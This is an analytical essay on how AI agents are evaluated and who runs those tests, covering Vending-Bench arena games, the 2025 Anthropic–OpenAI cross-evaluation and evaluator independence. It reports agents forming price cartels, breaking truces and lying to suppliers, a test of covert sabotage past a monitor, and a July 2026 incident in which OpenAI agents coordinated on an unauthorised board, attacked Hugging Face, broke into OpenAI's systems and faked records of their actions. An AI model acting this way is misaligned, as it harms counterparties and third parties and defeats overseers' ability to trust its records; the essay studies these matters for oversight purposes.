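Libero reports that Opus 5 broke 11 truces, Sol two and Kimi K3 one, and attributes the count to Andon. It is hard to tell whether Opus 5 was less trustworthy or just made more promises without knowing how many agreements each model made. But Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) later confirmed that Opus 5 proposed or joined cartels in all six of its Arena games.

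TechFeed notes that days before these findings appeared, Anthropic had said Opus 5 had the lowest rate of deceptive behaviour among its recent models. Both claims could be true, because a model that rarely deceives users in ordinary conversations can still break promises to competitors when its instructions reward only profit. But a customer who read only Anthropic's claim might not have expected the vending machine results.

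Some of the press named the wrong winner of the Arena round. According to TechFeed, Sol finished with about $7,400, Opus 5 with about $7,000 and Kimi K3 with about $3,200. But Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reported that Opus 5 had the highest balance, at $11,182, and Libero made the same mistake. Andon Labs' leaderboard lists that figure as Opus 5's average from running a machine alone. The scores on Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* page come from the same leaderboard, so comparing the two sites would not independently confirm them.

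The mix-up matters because the order changed when the agents met. Opus 5 averaged $11,182 alone and Sol $9,619, but Sol finished ahead in the Arena. Opus 4.7 had also led the solo test but lost to GPT-5.5 in the Arena. These reversals are weak further evidence that separate tests don't predict what happens between agents. The leaderboard gives margins of error of about $2,100 for Opus 5 and $1,300 for Sol, so chance could account for their solo order, and the gap between them in the Arena was even smaller, at $400.

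### The September round

Andon Labs' next round pitted Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and xAI's Grok 4.7 against each other in four games. Andon Labs reports that GPT-6 Sol won three of them and averaged $10,530, compared with $8,094 for Opus 5.5 and $7,930 for Grok 4.7. If the three agents were equally good, one of them would win at least three of four games about a third of the time, so the wins alone are weak evidence that GPT-6 Sol is better. The size of its lead and its solo score of $14,428, well above the other two agents' solo scores, make it more likely that GPT-6 Sol was the best at this task.

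None of the three agents colluded. Opus 5.5 considered price-fixing about 30 times and rejected it every time, a marked change from Opus 5. The two models faced different opponents, but that can't explain why Opus 5.5 rejected its own ideas.

All three models deceived suppliers. In one solo run, Opus 5.5 was paying $1.35 per soda but told a competing supplier that it paid $1.00, a price its own supplier had refused. The competing supplier matched the fake price. In its notes, Grok 4.7 wrote a policy of hiding duplicate shipments. GPT-6 Sol kept goods it hadn't paid for, and it was the first GPT model Andon had seen lie to suppliers.

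Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie only if the true figure was in front of the model when it wrote, or if the model's reasoning shows that it made the number up. This is a sensible way to exclude honest mistakes, but the second condition depends on how much of a model's reasoning an outsider can see. If one developer reveals less reasoning than another, the rule will catch fewer of its models' lies.

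### What the developers did with Andon's findings

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, publicised the result that favoured his company. He posted on X that GPT-5.5 had beaten Opus 4.7 with clean tactics, while Opus 4.7 lied to suppliers and denied refunds, according to Blockchain News' *GPT‑5.5 Beats Claude Opus 4.7 in Andon Labs’ Vending‑Bench Arena*. His post matches most of what Andon found, but calling GPT-5.5's tactics clean leaves out the price cartels.

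Having a neutral third party run the contest doesn't eliminate selective reporting. Andon decided what to test and published the unflattering parts, but each developer could still choose which of Andon's findings to repeat. People who follow a developer's announcements more closely than Andon's blog would get a biased selection of the results. They could look up the rest, though, which they couldn't have done if OpenAI had run the contest privately.

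Anthropic has used Andon's tests in its system cards. The card for Opus 4.6 included the model's record solo score, Inc. reports. In the same card, Anthropic acknowledged that Opus 4.6 was more willing than earlier models to manipulate or deceive other agents in one test with several agents and a narrow goal. An Andon co-founder wrote, in a post collected by Backlist, that the system card for Opus 4.8 helped explain that model's poor result because it listed weak resistance to adversarial agents among the model's failings. He was also pleased that Andon's findings had played a small part in the model's development.

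The practice described in that last remark is useful, since the point of finding a fault is to get it fixed. It also means that Andon has a relationship with the companies it ranks. Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026) reports that Andon's first real-world test was a partnership with Anthropic, in which Claude ran a vending machine at Anthropic's headquarters. Andon's shop in San Francisco also runs on Claude. One of Andon's founders, Lukas Petersson, once worked at Google, and the start-up incubator Y Combinator has backed the company.

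Andon's reports show little sign that the partnership made it lenient towards Claude. Until September, Claude models were responsible for most of the misconduct that Andon reported, and Andon has reported several times that Claude lost to OpenAI's models. But Andon's founders also want to draw attention to what AI agents can do, and stories about cartels and betrayal get more attention than stories about well-stocked vending machines. That could make every developer's agents look worse than they are without affecting which one comes first.

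### University tournaments

Academic groups have run far more games. In *CodeClash* (2025), John Yang, Kilian Lieret and colleagues had eight models from five developers compete by writing programs that play against each other in games such as poker and simulated robot combat. Each tournament lasted 15 rounds, and the models could revise their programs between rounds. Each of the 28 pairs of models played ten tournaments in each of six games, for a total of 1,680 tournaments, or 25,200 rounds.

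Claude Sonnet 4.5 came first overall, but the models' code became increasingly messy as the tournaments went on, and the best model lost every round against programs written by expert humans. All the models used the same simple harness.

The pool game that Huynh and colleagues ran has a similar breadth, with 3,950 games. Both groups played every model under rules that they set in advance and published, and neither had its own model in the contest. Their games are much simpler than running a business for a year. A player in the pool game makes ten choices, whereas a single solo run of Andon's test takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages, according to TechFeed.

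Cost explains some of the difference in scale. According to Andon Labs, one simulated year costs $104 in fees with GPT-6 Sol, $476 with Opus 5.5 and $810 with GPT-6 Astra. A thousand such years with Opus 5.5 would cost a university about $476,000 in fees, which a developer running its own model would not have to pay.

### Does it matter who ran them?

The outside researchers all tested several developers' models, as did Microsoft and Google. Anthropic used only Claude in its market and in its August 2026 experiments on sabotage. So developers sometimes test rivals' models, and their own models don't always do best in those tests.

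Andon has published the most unflattering findings about agents, but Anthropic has also reported that copies of Claude attacked each other with malware and that people with a weaker agent lost money without realising it. Neither of Anthropic's findings made a competitor look better by comparison. The argument for neutral third parties is mostly about what a developer would publish after its agent cheated a rival's agent in a test the developer ran itself, and nobody has seen that happen yet.

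Google's chess tournament and Andon's cartel experiments used different games as well as different hosts, so the difference in their results can't be attributed to whether a developer or an outsider ran them. To separate the host's effect from the game's, different hosts would have to run the same game with the same models, much as Oostrom compared trials of the same drugs under different sponsors. No two of these experiments allow that comparison.

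There are also too few of these experiments to learn much from counting wins, as Heres and colleagues did with 30 abstracts. If each contest were between the host's agent and one equally good rival, it would take six contests, all won by the host, for the result to be significant at the usual 5% level (2 × 0.5⁶ is about 3%). Google's tournament is the only one of these experiments in which a developer entered its own models against several rivals' models, and Google lost.

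Running the same contest under two hosts would be more informative, but a modest bias would still be hard to detect. A 10% boost to Opus 5's solo score would add about $1,100, roughly half the leaderboard's margin of error for that model. The margin shrinks with the square root of the number of runs, so cutting it from $2,094 to $500 would take about 88 runs instead of five. At Opus 5.5's price, that would cost around $42,000 for one model and one host.

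No two developers have jointly run an experiment in which their agents deal with each other. The closest was in 2025, when Anthropic and OpenAI each ran its own safety tests on the other's models, but the models did not deal with each other in those tests.

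## Do developers shade results when they measure rivals' models?

Developers do measure rivals' models, but mostly one model at a time. These tests give some evidence of how fairly a developer treats a rival, but only indirect evidence about agents that deal with each other. Setting up a rival's model badly would raise the developer's own score in the bicycle sale but not in a separate test, so a developer that reports separate tests fairly has resisted less temptation than it would face in the sale.

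### What Anthropic and OpenAI found in each other's models

In June and early July 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI each ran their internal safety tests on the other's public models, and both published the results on 27 August. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) reports Anthropic's tests of OpenAI's GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini alongside Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. OpenAI (2025) ran its own tests on the same six models.

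Both companies used the ordinary API, the paid connection that other firms' software uses to call a model. Each also relaxed some of the safety filters around its models so that the other's tests could run. Neither company tested the other's unreleased models or finished products such as ChatGPT.

Anthropic mostly looked for harmful behaviour. A Claude model played the user in long simulated conversations, and Claude also scored the transcripts. Claude therefore talked to OpenAI's models, but to test them rather than compete with them. Anthropic's main conclusion was that o3 and o4-mini were aligned as well as its own models or better. Of the six models, only o3 didn't struggle with sycophancy, the habit of flattering users and agreeing with them too readily.

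GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 did worse, often helping with plainly harmful requests. In one simulation, GPT-4.1 advised a firm to move a cautious 68-year-old widow's money into leveraged funds and crypto, which would roughly triple the firm's fees. Claude Opus 4 showed many of the same faults, but usually only when given a more elaborate pretext.

Anthropic's report is inconsistent about o4-mini. Its summary rates the model at least as good as Claude overall, but a later passage groups it with GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 as worse on many measures. Anyone who read only the summary would have too favourable a view of a competitor's model, though we would expect the opposite if Anthropic were simply biased against its rivals.

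OpenAI's results were mixed. The Claude models were the best at following an operator's instructions when a user pushed against them. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini better resisted jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. On factual questions without web access, the Claude models refused to answer up to 70% of the time. In one of those tests, o3 gave more than twice as many fully correct answers as the Claude models, but also more false ones. In tests for scheming, such as claiming to have finished an impossible coding task, o3 and Sonnet 4 did best, and OpenAI saw almost no difference overall between the two companies' models.

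The two reports largely agree where they overlap. Both companies rated o3 highly and found GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 easier to misuse. These are probably the safest conclusions from the exchange, since the companies used different tests and had opposed interests.

### Unfair to the rival, and to themselves

Both companies warned readers against precise comparisons. Some of the unfairness they cited put the company running the test at a disadvantage.

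Anthropic used a harness it had built and optimised for Claude. In most of its tests, the harness described tools in plain text instead of using OpenAI's dedicated feature for them. GPT-4o and o3 made clear tool-use errors in about 6% of all transcripts, typically by writing that they would use a tool and then ending their turn without using it. Bowman and colleagues attributed these errors to the harness. They didn't think it had changed the results on misuse or sycophancy much, but were less sure about the complicated scenarios with many tools.

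The same harness also discarded the models' hidden reasoning between turns, which could have hurt o3 and o4-mini most. But Anthropic handicapped its own models too, by running them without extended thinking in its main set of simulated conversations. Anthropic also wrote its blackmail scenarios with Claude's known faults in mind, so they may have missed faults peculiar to OpenAI's models.

A poor test setup can make a rival's agent look safer as well as less capable. In one of Anthropic's tests, a model has to complete an ordinary task while also carrying out a harmful one without a monitor noticing. The Claude models succeeded at the sabotage far more often than OpenAI's did, so in absolute terms they looked more dangerous. Anthropic attributed most of the difference to its own harness, which had made OpenAI's models less capable in general.

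OpenAI's tests had the reverse problem. For the test of conflicting instructions, human testers had searched for prompts that made particular OpenAI models fail, and OpenAI then gave Claude those same prompts word for word. OpenAI had also developed almost all of the scheming scenarios against its own smaller models. A test built around one model's weak points tends to make other models look better, so OpenAI expected Claude to do well on the conflicting-instructions test.

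OpenAI also found that its automatic grader made mistakes with every model, but more of them with Claude. One prompt asked how a landlord could hide his prejudice against babies, the old and the disabled. Claude Opus 4 told him to judge applicants by lawful criteria such as income and rental history, and the grader marked this as a failure. After checking a large selection of results by hand, OpenAI concluded that these errors explained most of Claude's apparent deficit against o3 and o4-mini on that test. A company that wanted to shade the result could have skipped this check, without falsifying anything.

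Access was also unequal. Anthropic couldn't use tests that depend on reading a model's private reasoning, while OpenAI could read and quote Claude's. Andon's rule for identifying lies had a similar weakness.

The companies exchanged results before publication, which Anthropic said was meant to prevent major misunderstandings. This was sensible, because a model's developer is the most likely to spot a faulty setup. It is unclear whether they exchanged full drafts or whether either changed its report as a result. But each company also knew that its rival was about to publish a report on the models it had built, which was a good reason to go easy on the rival's. The findings about GPT-4.1 are too blunt for the companies to have held back all serious criticism, but if each had left out only the result most embarrassing to the other, the reports would look much like the published ones.

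Both companies also promoted their own models a little. OpenAI wrote that GPT-5, which it launched after the testing period, had improved on sycophancy and misuse, and Anthropic made similar claims for Claude Opus 4.1. Neither company based these claims on its rival's tests.

### Why there has been no second exchange

The two companies seem to have come close to repeating the exercise, according to The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI*. *OpenAI, Anthropic weigh cross-testing deal as AI safety concerns grow* (Rai, 2026) describes a legally binding agreement under which each company would have tested the other's commercial models through the API and kept none of the data.

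Rai described the talks as ongoing in late September 2026. Two days later, Ehsan wrote in *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI* (2026) that the companies had reached the contract stage and then dropped the deal for unknown reasons. Both accounts are second-hand, so the status of the deal is uncertain. Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026) reports wider cooperation between the labs, which may not include testing one another's models.

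The companies have several reasons to hesitate. Ehsan mentions distillation, in which a developer trains a cheaper model on the outputs of a stronger one. A rival with permission to ask thousands of probing questions could collect useful training material, although a ban on keeping data would reduce that risk. Another reason is liability, because if Anthropic warned OpenAI in writing about a fault and OpenAI released the model anyway, the warning could become evidence in court.

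Rival developers may also have little goodwill toward each other. Engadget's *OpenAI and Anthropic conducted safety evaluations of each other's AI systems* notes that Anthropic had cut off OpenAI's access to its tools in the same month the joint results appeared. Anthropic accused OpenAI of breaking its terms of service by having programmers use Claude while building new GPT models.

Bowman and colleagues expected such exchanges to remain a small part of Anthropic's safety testing, because they take a lot of organising and require expertise in an unfamiliar model. OpenAI has since signed agreements with four outside evaluators, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, and none of them is a rival developer.

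Most of the direct evidence therefore comes from one friendly exchange. It may not be typical, because companies that expect a rival to treat them unfairly, or that expect to do badly, can decline to take part.

### Developers' figures beside independent ones

A more routine check is to compare the score a developer reports for a rival's model with the score an outsider measures. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests how well agents do tasks on a computer's command line, Anthropic reported 57.9% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models, measured 60%. Anthropic's figure is lower, as it would be if Anthropic were shading the score, but a gap of about two points is too small to be much evidence of shading.

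Suppose a test has 100 tasks. A model always gets the same result on 50 of them and has an even chance of passing each of the other 50. Its score will vary from run to run by about √(50 × 0.25) = 3.5 points, so two testers who each run the test once will typically get scores about 3.5 × √2 = 5 points apart. If each tester averages five runs, chance alone will still produce gaps of about 2.2 points.

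The harness could also easily explain the gap, since changing it can move a model's score by far more than two points. For the same reason, a small gap doesn't prove fair treatment. If Anthropic's harness generally produced scores five points higher than the one Artificial Analysis used, a fair test would have given Astra about 65%, and 57.9% would look unfairly low.

Closely matched pairs of this kind are hard to find. The FrontierMath gap was much larger, but it concerned a developer's own model. OpenAI's score for o3 was more than twice what Epoch later measured for the public version, perhaps because the setups differed. Two pairs can't establish a pattern, but they fit the idea that developers widen the gap between their own models and rivals' mainly by putting great effort into testing their own. A developer can do this without treating a rival's model any worse than an average outsider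 would.

### Tables in which a rival wins

Developers also publish comparisons that they lose. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that Astra scored 57.2% with tools on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, while Anthropic's Fable 5.1 scored 65.0%. OpenAI's GDPval study, which tests models on tasks from people's jobs, ranked a Claude model first. OpenAI would have left out both results if it cared only about looking best.

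GDPval is the better evidence because OpenAI created the test and could probably have withheld the result without anyone noticing. Humanity's Last Exam is well known, and anyone can run a public model on it, so leaving out Fable 5.1's score would have hidden little and might have looked evasive. Developers' tables also often copy a rival's score from the rival's own announcement. If OpenAI did that for Humanity's Last Exam, the score is evidence that it copied a number honestly, but not of how it would have set up Fable 5.1 itself.

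The more serious reply is that readers can't tell from a published table which tests were left out. Suppose company A runs 20 tests, and its model wins 12 and loses 8. If A publishes all the wins and two of the losses, readers will see a record of 12 to 2. Every number in the table is correct, and the two losses make A look candid. Those losses show that A doesn't hide every defeat, but readers still can't tell how many others it left out.

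### The practical case for letting developers do it

Even a somewhat biased developer may be a useful tester, because it can find things that others would miss. Bowman and colleagues argue that no single team can explore every way to build a scenario in which a model might misbehave. OpenAI said it learned from Anthropic's tests of whistleblowing and other odd behaviour, which covered less conventional situations than OpenAI's own tests did. A company that has spent months learning how its own agent cheats will have good ideas about where to look for cheating in a rival's agent.

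Developers can also afford large experiments. Anthropic averaged its main misuse scores over roughly 1,250 long conversations. A developer running a market experiment with its own agents and a rival's would pay list price only for the rival's.

Early warning could be the greatest advantage of having developers run these tests. A developer has its next model before any customer does, so it could test how that model bargains with rivals' current agents and fix problems before release. The 2025 exchange offered little early warning because it covered only public models, and OpenAI had already launched GPT-5 by the time the reports came out.

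A rival wants to find faults in a model, so it may look harder than a friendly evaluator would. The same motive will tempt it to exaggerate what it finds, but if it publishes enough transcripts for others to check, an exaggerated fault is easier to deal with than an undiscovered one.

Developers can do much of this work without their rivals' cooperation. Anthropic has published a comparison of its own models with those of OpenAI, Google and xAI, led by members of its fellowship programme with researchers from Thinking Machines Lab. They tested the models on more than 300,000 scenarios, each of which forced a choice between competing principles. The responses differed widely, even between models from the same company. The researchers were looking for gaps in the written rules that developers give their models, which left less room for self-promotion than a ranking would have.

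These advantages don't depend on the developer's evaluation being the final one. OpenAI said that common testing software would make future exchanges easier, and that government institutes and other independent evaluators were particularly useful for this. Bowman and colleagues thought publishing test materials for anyone to use would scale better than close coordination between labs.

### Is joint testing legal?

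American antitrust law can prohibit agreements between competitors, and companies would usually need one to test each other's agents. Felstead (2026) explains in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* that Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts condemn some of these outright, such as price-fixing, but judge most others under the "rule of reason", which weighs the benefits to competition against the harm. If company A buys access to company B's model and publishes what it finds, the companies have not agreed to test their models together, so Section 1 is much less of a worry.

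Felstead thinks most safety collaborations would probably survive a challenge, but that uncertainty may still deter companies. He suggests this might be why the 2025 exchange covered only public models. The Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission withdrew their guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024. By July 2026 they were working on new ones, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026).

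Officials have since been fairly reassuring about testing. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* collects statements from current and former enforcers, who mostly doubted that AI companies needed an exemption. Jonathan Kanter, who used to run the Justice Department's antitrust division, said the law doesn't prohibit legitimate collaboration on safety. The division's current head offered to meet with any lab that had a concern. Mondaq concludes that enforcers seem to think existing law can accommodate joint testing, but warns that private litigants may be more aggressive.

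Agreements to slow down development are much riskier, because they can look like agreements to restrict output. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* finds that existing legal safe harbours would only partly protect them. Consumers have already sued four companies over an alleged pact of this kind. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs built their complaint from the companies' public statements. As late as November, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce was still asking experts in *AI & Antitrust* (2026) whether safety cooperation fitted existing law or needed clearer guidance.

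Carmakers collaborated lawfully on technology to reduce emissions, but then agreed not to do better than the law required. The European Commission fined them about a billion dollars, according to Clubic's *Les géants de l’IA veulent ralentir*. Two AI developers that tested each other's agents for deception might run a similar risk if they then agreed on how much honesty was enough.

Antitrust therefore looks like a poor excuse for refusing to test public models together. It gives companies more reason to be cautious with unreleased models, since sharing those could reveal upcoming launches and their timing to a competitor.

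### Data that would settle the question

To measure shading properly, researchers would need a developer and an independent tester to each score the developer's model and a rival's on the same test at about the same time. Suppose company A reports 66% for its own model and 58% for B's, while the independent tester gets 62% and 60%. A's figure is 4 points higher than the tester's for its own model and 2 points lower for B's, so the tilt in A's favor is 4 − (−2) = 6 points. This calculation cancels out anything that raises or lowers both models' scores equally, such as a better harness.

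A single tilt could still be due to chance. If chance makes each gap between the two testers vary by 5 points, the tilt will vary by about 7. Researchers would then need around 100 such comparisons to have an 80% chance of detecting an average tilt of 2 points, but only about 11 for an average tilt of 6.

They would also have to collect two sets of scores. In the first, both testers would use the same model versions, harness and reasoning effort, so any remaining tilt in the developer's favour would have to come from how it ran the test or chose which runs to report. But the choice of harness is one of the main ways a developer can favour itself, and matching the harnesses would hide that. In the second set, each tester would pick its own setup, which would show how much that choice affects the scores.

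The same design would work for agents that deal with each other. Company A and an outsider would each run the bicycle sale with the same two agents in both roles, and researchers would compare how much of the £200 A's agent got in the two sets of results. They would still see only the comparisons A had published, so they would need a record of every test A ran to find out what it left out.

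## How neutral are the outside evaluators?

The comparison above, in which an outsider repeats company A's tests, works only if the outsider favors neither A nor B. An evaluator that takes no money from either company may still need access to their models.

### Ways to depend on a developer

Money is the most obvious tie between evaluators and developers. A developer can pay an evaluator a fee or give it free credits for running models. Credits probably cost the developer less than their list price, but a small group may be unable to run a study without them.

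Access may matter more, because an evaluator needs the developer's permission to test a model before its release, and the developer can refuse next time without giving a reason. Early access usually comes with a confidentiality agreement and often gives the developer the right to review drafts. Review can catch mistakes, such as a badly configured harness, but the developer may also ask for gentler wording. The evaluator then has to decide how hard to argue with a company whose next model it wants to test.

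Other ties are personal. An evaluator's staff may own shares in a developer, have worked for one, or hope to work for one. Former employment can leave people loyal or disillusioned, so its effect is hard to judge. Daniel Kokotajlo and Heidy Khlaaf, for example, both used to work at OpenAI, and both criticise the industry in The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash* (2026). An evaluator may also share a funder with a developer. Or it may want one company to lead the field even though it gets nothing in return, perhaps because it thinks that company is the most careful.

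When an evaluator compares developers, it matters a lot whether these ties are equal. Suppose a testing firm earns £100,000 a year from company A and £20,000 from company B. It has five times as much to lose by annoying A, so readers should worry that it will favour A's agent. If each company paid £60,000, the firm would have little reason to favour either agent in the bicycle sale, but a finding that both agents fix prices could cost it the whole £120,000. Equal ties make an evaluator a better judge of which agent won, but may make it slower to report faults the companies share.

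Some well-known evaluators have had closer ties to some developers than to others. Andon Labs has a partnership with Anthropic, and OpenAI paid for Epoch AI's FrontierMath benchmark.

### When the audited party pays

None of this proves that dependence changes what evaluators report. The best causal evidence comes from factories in Gujarat, India, where many plants have to hire private auditors to measure their pollution and report it to the state regulator. Normally, each plant chooses and pays its own auditor.

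Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, randomly divided 473 plants into two groups. One group kept the old system. In the other, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a common pool and had other engineers repeat a random sample of the readings. In the second year, the auditors' pay also depended on their accuracy.

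Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants broke the limit for particulates (fine particles in the air), but repeat measurements showed that 59% did. Even if every reported violation was real, 52 of every 93 passes were false. The regulator could therefore learn almost nothing from a pass, because a plant that had passed was still about 56% likely to be breaking the limit, compared with 59% for any plant.

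The new system made auditors about 80% less likely to report a reading as compliant when it wasn't. The plants also cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, presumably because they expected the regulator to learn the truth. Auditors who worked in both groups were more truthful where the new rules applied, so the incentives seem to have mattered more than the auditors' characters. The experiment can't show how much each rule change contributed, because the researchers introduced them all together.

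Credit ratings are a second case, though the evidence is weaker because it doesn't come from a randomised experiment. In the early 1970s, Moody's charged companies for rating their bonds, while Standard & Poor's (S&P) charged investors. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) found that S&P rated the same bonds lower than Moody's did. After S&P also started charging companies in 1974, its ratings rose and the difference disappeared. S&P gave higher ratings only to bonds where its conflict of interest was greater, such as those that could bring it higher fees.

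Outsiders can repeat a test of a public AI model much more easily than they can remeasure a plant's smoke from last month. But Gujarat's plants had to let auditors in, while AI developers can mostly choose whether to admit an evaluator. An evaluator that declines a fee therefore reproduces only part of the Gujarat reform, because developers still mostly pick their evaluators and usually nobody repeats a test of an unreleased model.

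### What evaluators agree to

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for large AI developers, describes what its members want from outside evaluators. These evaluators might check a developer's own tests, for example by rerunning them, or test a model with methods they chose themselves. They might also provide expertise the developer lacks, such as knowledge of dangerous pathogens, in which case they act more like temporary staff than judges.

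The Forum expects developers to decide when to bring in outsiders and how deeply to involve them. It recommends giving outsiders "only the minimum information necessary", although it accepts that some work requires extensive access to the model. It would let a developer's own employees do the independent testing if they were separate enough from the main team. It also concedes that nobody has settled how to fund outside assessment in the long run. Its account doesn't cover general performance comparisons, so a developer could follow all its advice without letting an outsider test its agent against a rival's.

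OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes the terms in more detail. OpenAI has given some evaluators early versions of models, versions with fewer safeguards, and direct access to a model's reasoning. Access to the reasoning would help anyone apply Andon's rule for identifying lies. In return, evaluators sign non-disclosure agreements, and OpenAI reviews and approves what they publish. It says it does this to protect confidential information and check the facts. It offers to pay all its outside evaluators in money or credits, though some decline, and it says payment never depends on the results.

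OpenAI also published excerpts from its contracts. One lets evaluators use their work for non-commercial research, but only if they submit it for OpenAI's written approval before publishing. The clause, as quoted, doesn't limit OpenAI's grounds for refusing. Another excerpt makes both the evaluator's work and the terms of the agreement confidential, so an evaluator might need OpenAI's permission to disclose those terms.

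A confidentiality agreement can also limit what evaluators do with an alarming result. Beth Barnes, who runs METR, a non-profit that measures what AI agents can do, discussed this in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers charity. She said that METR's work up to then hadn't provided meaningful oversight. Under its non-disclosure agreements, METR had no formal permission to alert anyone if it found something worrying. (Barnes is herself a former employee of OpenAI and DeepMind.)

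The restrictions are looser for released models. Another of OpenAI's excerpts exempts non-commercial research on publicly available versions from its confidentiality rules. A university that ran the bicycle sale with public models might not need a special contract, in which case OpenAI would have no draft to approve.

Even an outside evaluator would have to accept each developer's terms of service. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) argued in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* that rules against misuse also discourage honest safety research. A researcher who tries to make a model misbehave can look like someone trying to abuse it, and may lose their account or fear a lawsuit. They asked companies to promise not to punish research done in good faith. Misuse rules differ from a DeWitt clause, which forbids publishing results, but they could deter some of the same studies,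 particularly tests of whether agents will deceive or collude.

Access can also bias a comparison when developers give evaluators unequal help. If A's engineers spend a week helping a university set up A's agent and B's engineers don't reply to emails, A's agent will probably do better. The university might have no preference between them and still publish a result that favours A.

### Six days inside OpenAI

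In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its agents' hacking skills when hundreds of them attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI models. OpenAI then invited Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another AI safety non-profit, to investigate. Their 2026 report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, describes the terms of their work as well as their findings, which makes this an unusually good case for judging how independent such an investigation can be.

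The findings were embarrassing for OpenAI, and an evaluator that only wanted to please the company would be unlikely to have published them. About 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another had used an unauthorised message board, and about 700 of them took part in the attack. In roughly 7% of the transcripts, agents had faked part of the record of their own actions.

OpenAI had a lot of influence over which questions the investigators could answer. It set the dates, from 26 June to 13 July, and the two sides agreed on seven questions. OpenAI had asked for one of them, whether the design of the hacking test had contributed to the misbehaviour. This was a reasonable question, and the answer was broadly yes, because many of the tasks were impossible and the agents looked for ways to cheat. It was also convenient for OpenAI, since the answer puts some of the blame on the test.

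The agreement left out several less convenient questions: whether the incident was part of a wider pattern, how training had produced the behaviour and whether OpenAI's planned fixes would work. The investigators also didn't cover the agents' later break-in to OpenAI's own systems. According to The Indian Express, Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood, thought this break-in was probably more important for understanding how serious the incident was and whether OpenAI was fixing the problem.

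OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report, except for a general description of the investigation's scope and terms. But the investigators could state at the top whether OpenAI had removed anything important without an explanation that both sides accepted. They said it hadn't. OpenAI limited them to 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, compared with more than 100 in a private version. It also commented on the draft, and the investigators changed some of the structure, emphasis and tone.

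The investigators also had limited time. They could study the logs only at OpenAI's offices, and the original plan was for a two-day visit. They started with about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. OpenAI invited them back twice, for a total of six days, and eventually shared about 1,300 transcripts. Wijk and colleagues checked this larger set by picking 100 messages at random and looking for the agents that had written them. They concluded that well over 95% of the relevant messages came from agents in the set.

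According to Cotra, the evaluators' view of the incident changed a lot over those six days, and they learned about the complex way the agents organised themselves only on the last day. OpenAI deserves credit for inviting them back, but if it hadn't, the same independent evaluators would have given the public a much poorer report.

METR took no fee, in line with its usual policy, but the team used about $400,000 worth of free credits. It needed them to have AI agents analyse the transcripts, which were far too long for people to read.

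OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did this analysis, and it had also made up about 5% of the agents involved in the attack. The investigators found that it often accepted the attacking agents' view of events, and they couldn't rule out that it had lied to them. They also needed OpenAI to switch off filters that had interfered with their analysis, which an ordinary customer couldn't have arranged. Running another developer's model on the same transcripts might have exposed some errors, though OpenAI would presumably have hesitated to send a rival that much of its models' private reasoning.

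Wijk and colleagues write in a footnote that METR relies on strong working relationships with companies, and that they didn't want to discourage developers from inviting investigators in future. They say these concerns affected some of their judgement calls during drafting, editing and redaction, but that they stand by their conclusions. They don't say that they softened any particular finding. Although METR had declined OpenAI's money, it still had a reason to consider how OpenAI would react, as critics of voluntary access would expect.

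The evaluators' worry about discouraging other companies also matters for comparisons. Suppose agents from companies A and B have equally serious accidents, but only A lets investigators in. Readers will get a long report about A's failures and perhaps a short press release about B's. They may conclude that B is safer, even though the only difference is that A was more open.

OpenAI said in a statement quoted in The Indian Express that the collaboration had set an important precedent, and that it would use what it had learned to better support future investigations. Khlaaf, now at the AI Now Institute, a policy research group, thinks AI companies could allow much more access. She points out that makers of nuclear and aviation systems also care about their intellectual property, yet outsiders can examine those systems. METR has also asked for more. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging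 Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, it wants investigators to trace misbehaviour back to training and judge whether the developer's remedies would work, which could take weeks or months.

### What most reports leave out

Readers can weigh the ties between METR and OpenAI because the investigators described them. Few evaluation reports describe such ties. In *Audit Cards*, Staufer, Yang and colleagues (2025) examined 20 reports on leading AI models from 2023 to 2025, some by developers and some by outsiders. They scored the completeness of each report's disclosures from 0 to 2, not the quality of the tests. A report could get full marks for disclosing that nobody had reviewed it, as long as it explained why.

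Only 3 of the 20 reports gave details of how the evaluators were chosen, their conflicts of interest or their contracts. Those details were mostly about people recruited to provide human scores for comparison, not the evaluators. Seven reports specified the evaluators' access and resources. The average score was 0.15 for conflicts and contracts and 0.35 for access, compared with 1.25 for what the evaluators had tested.

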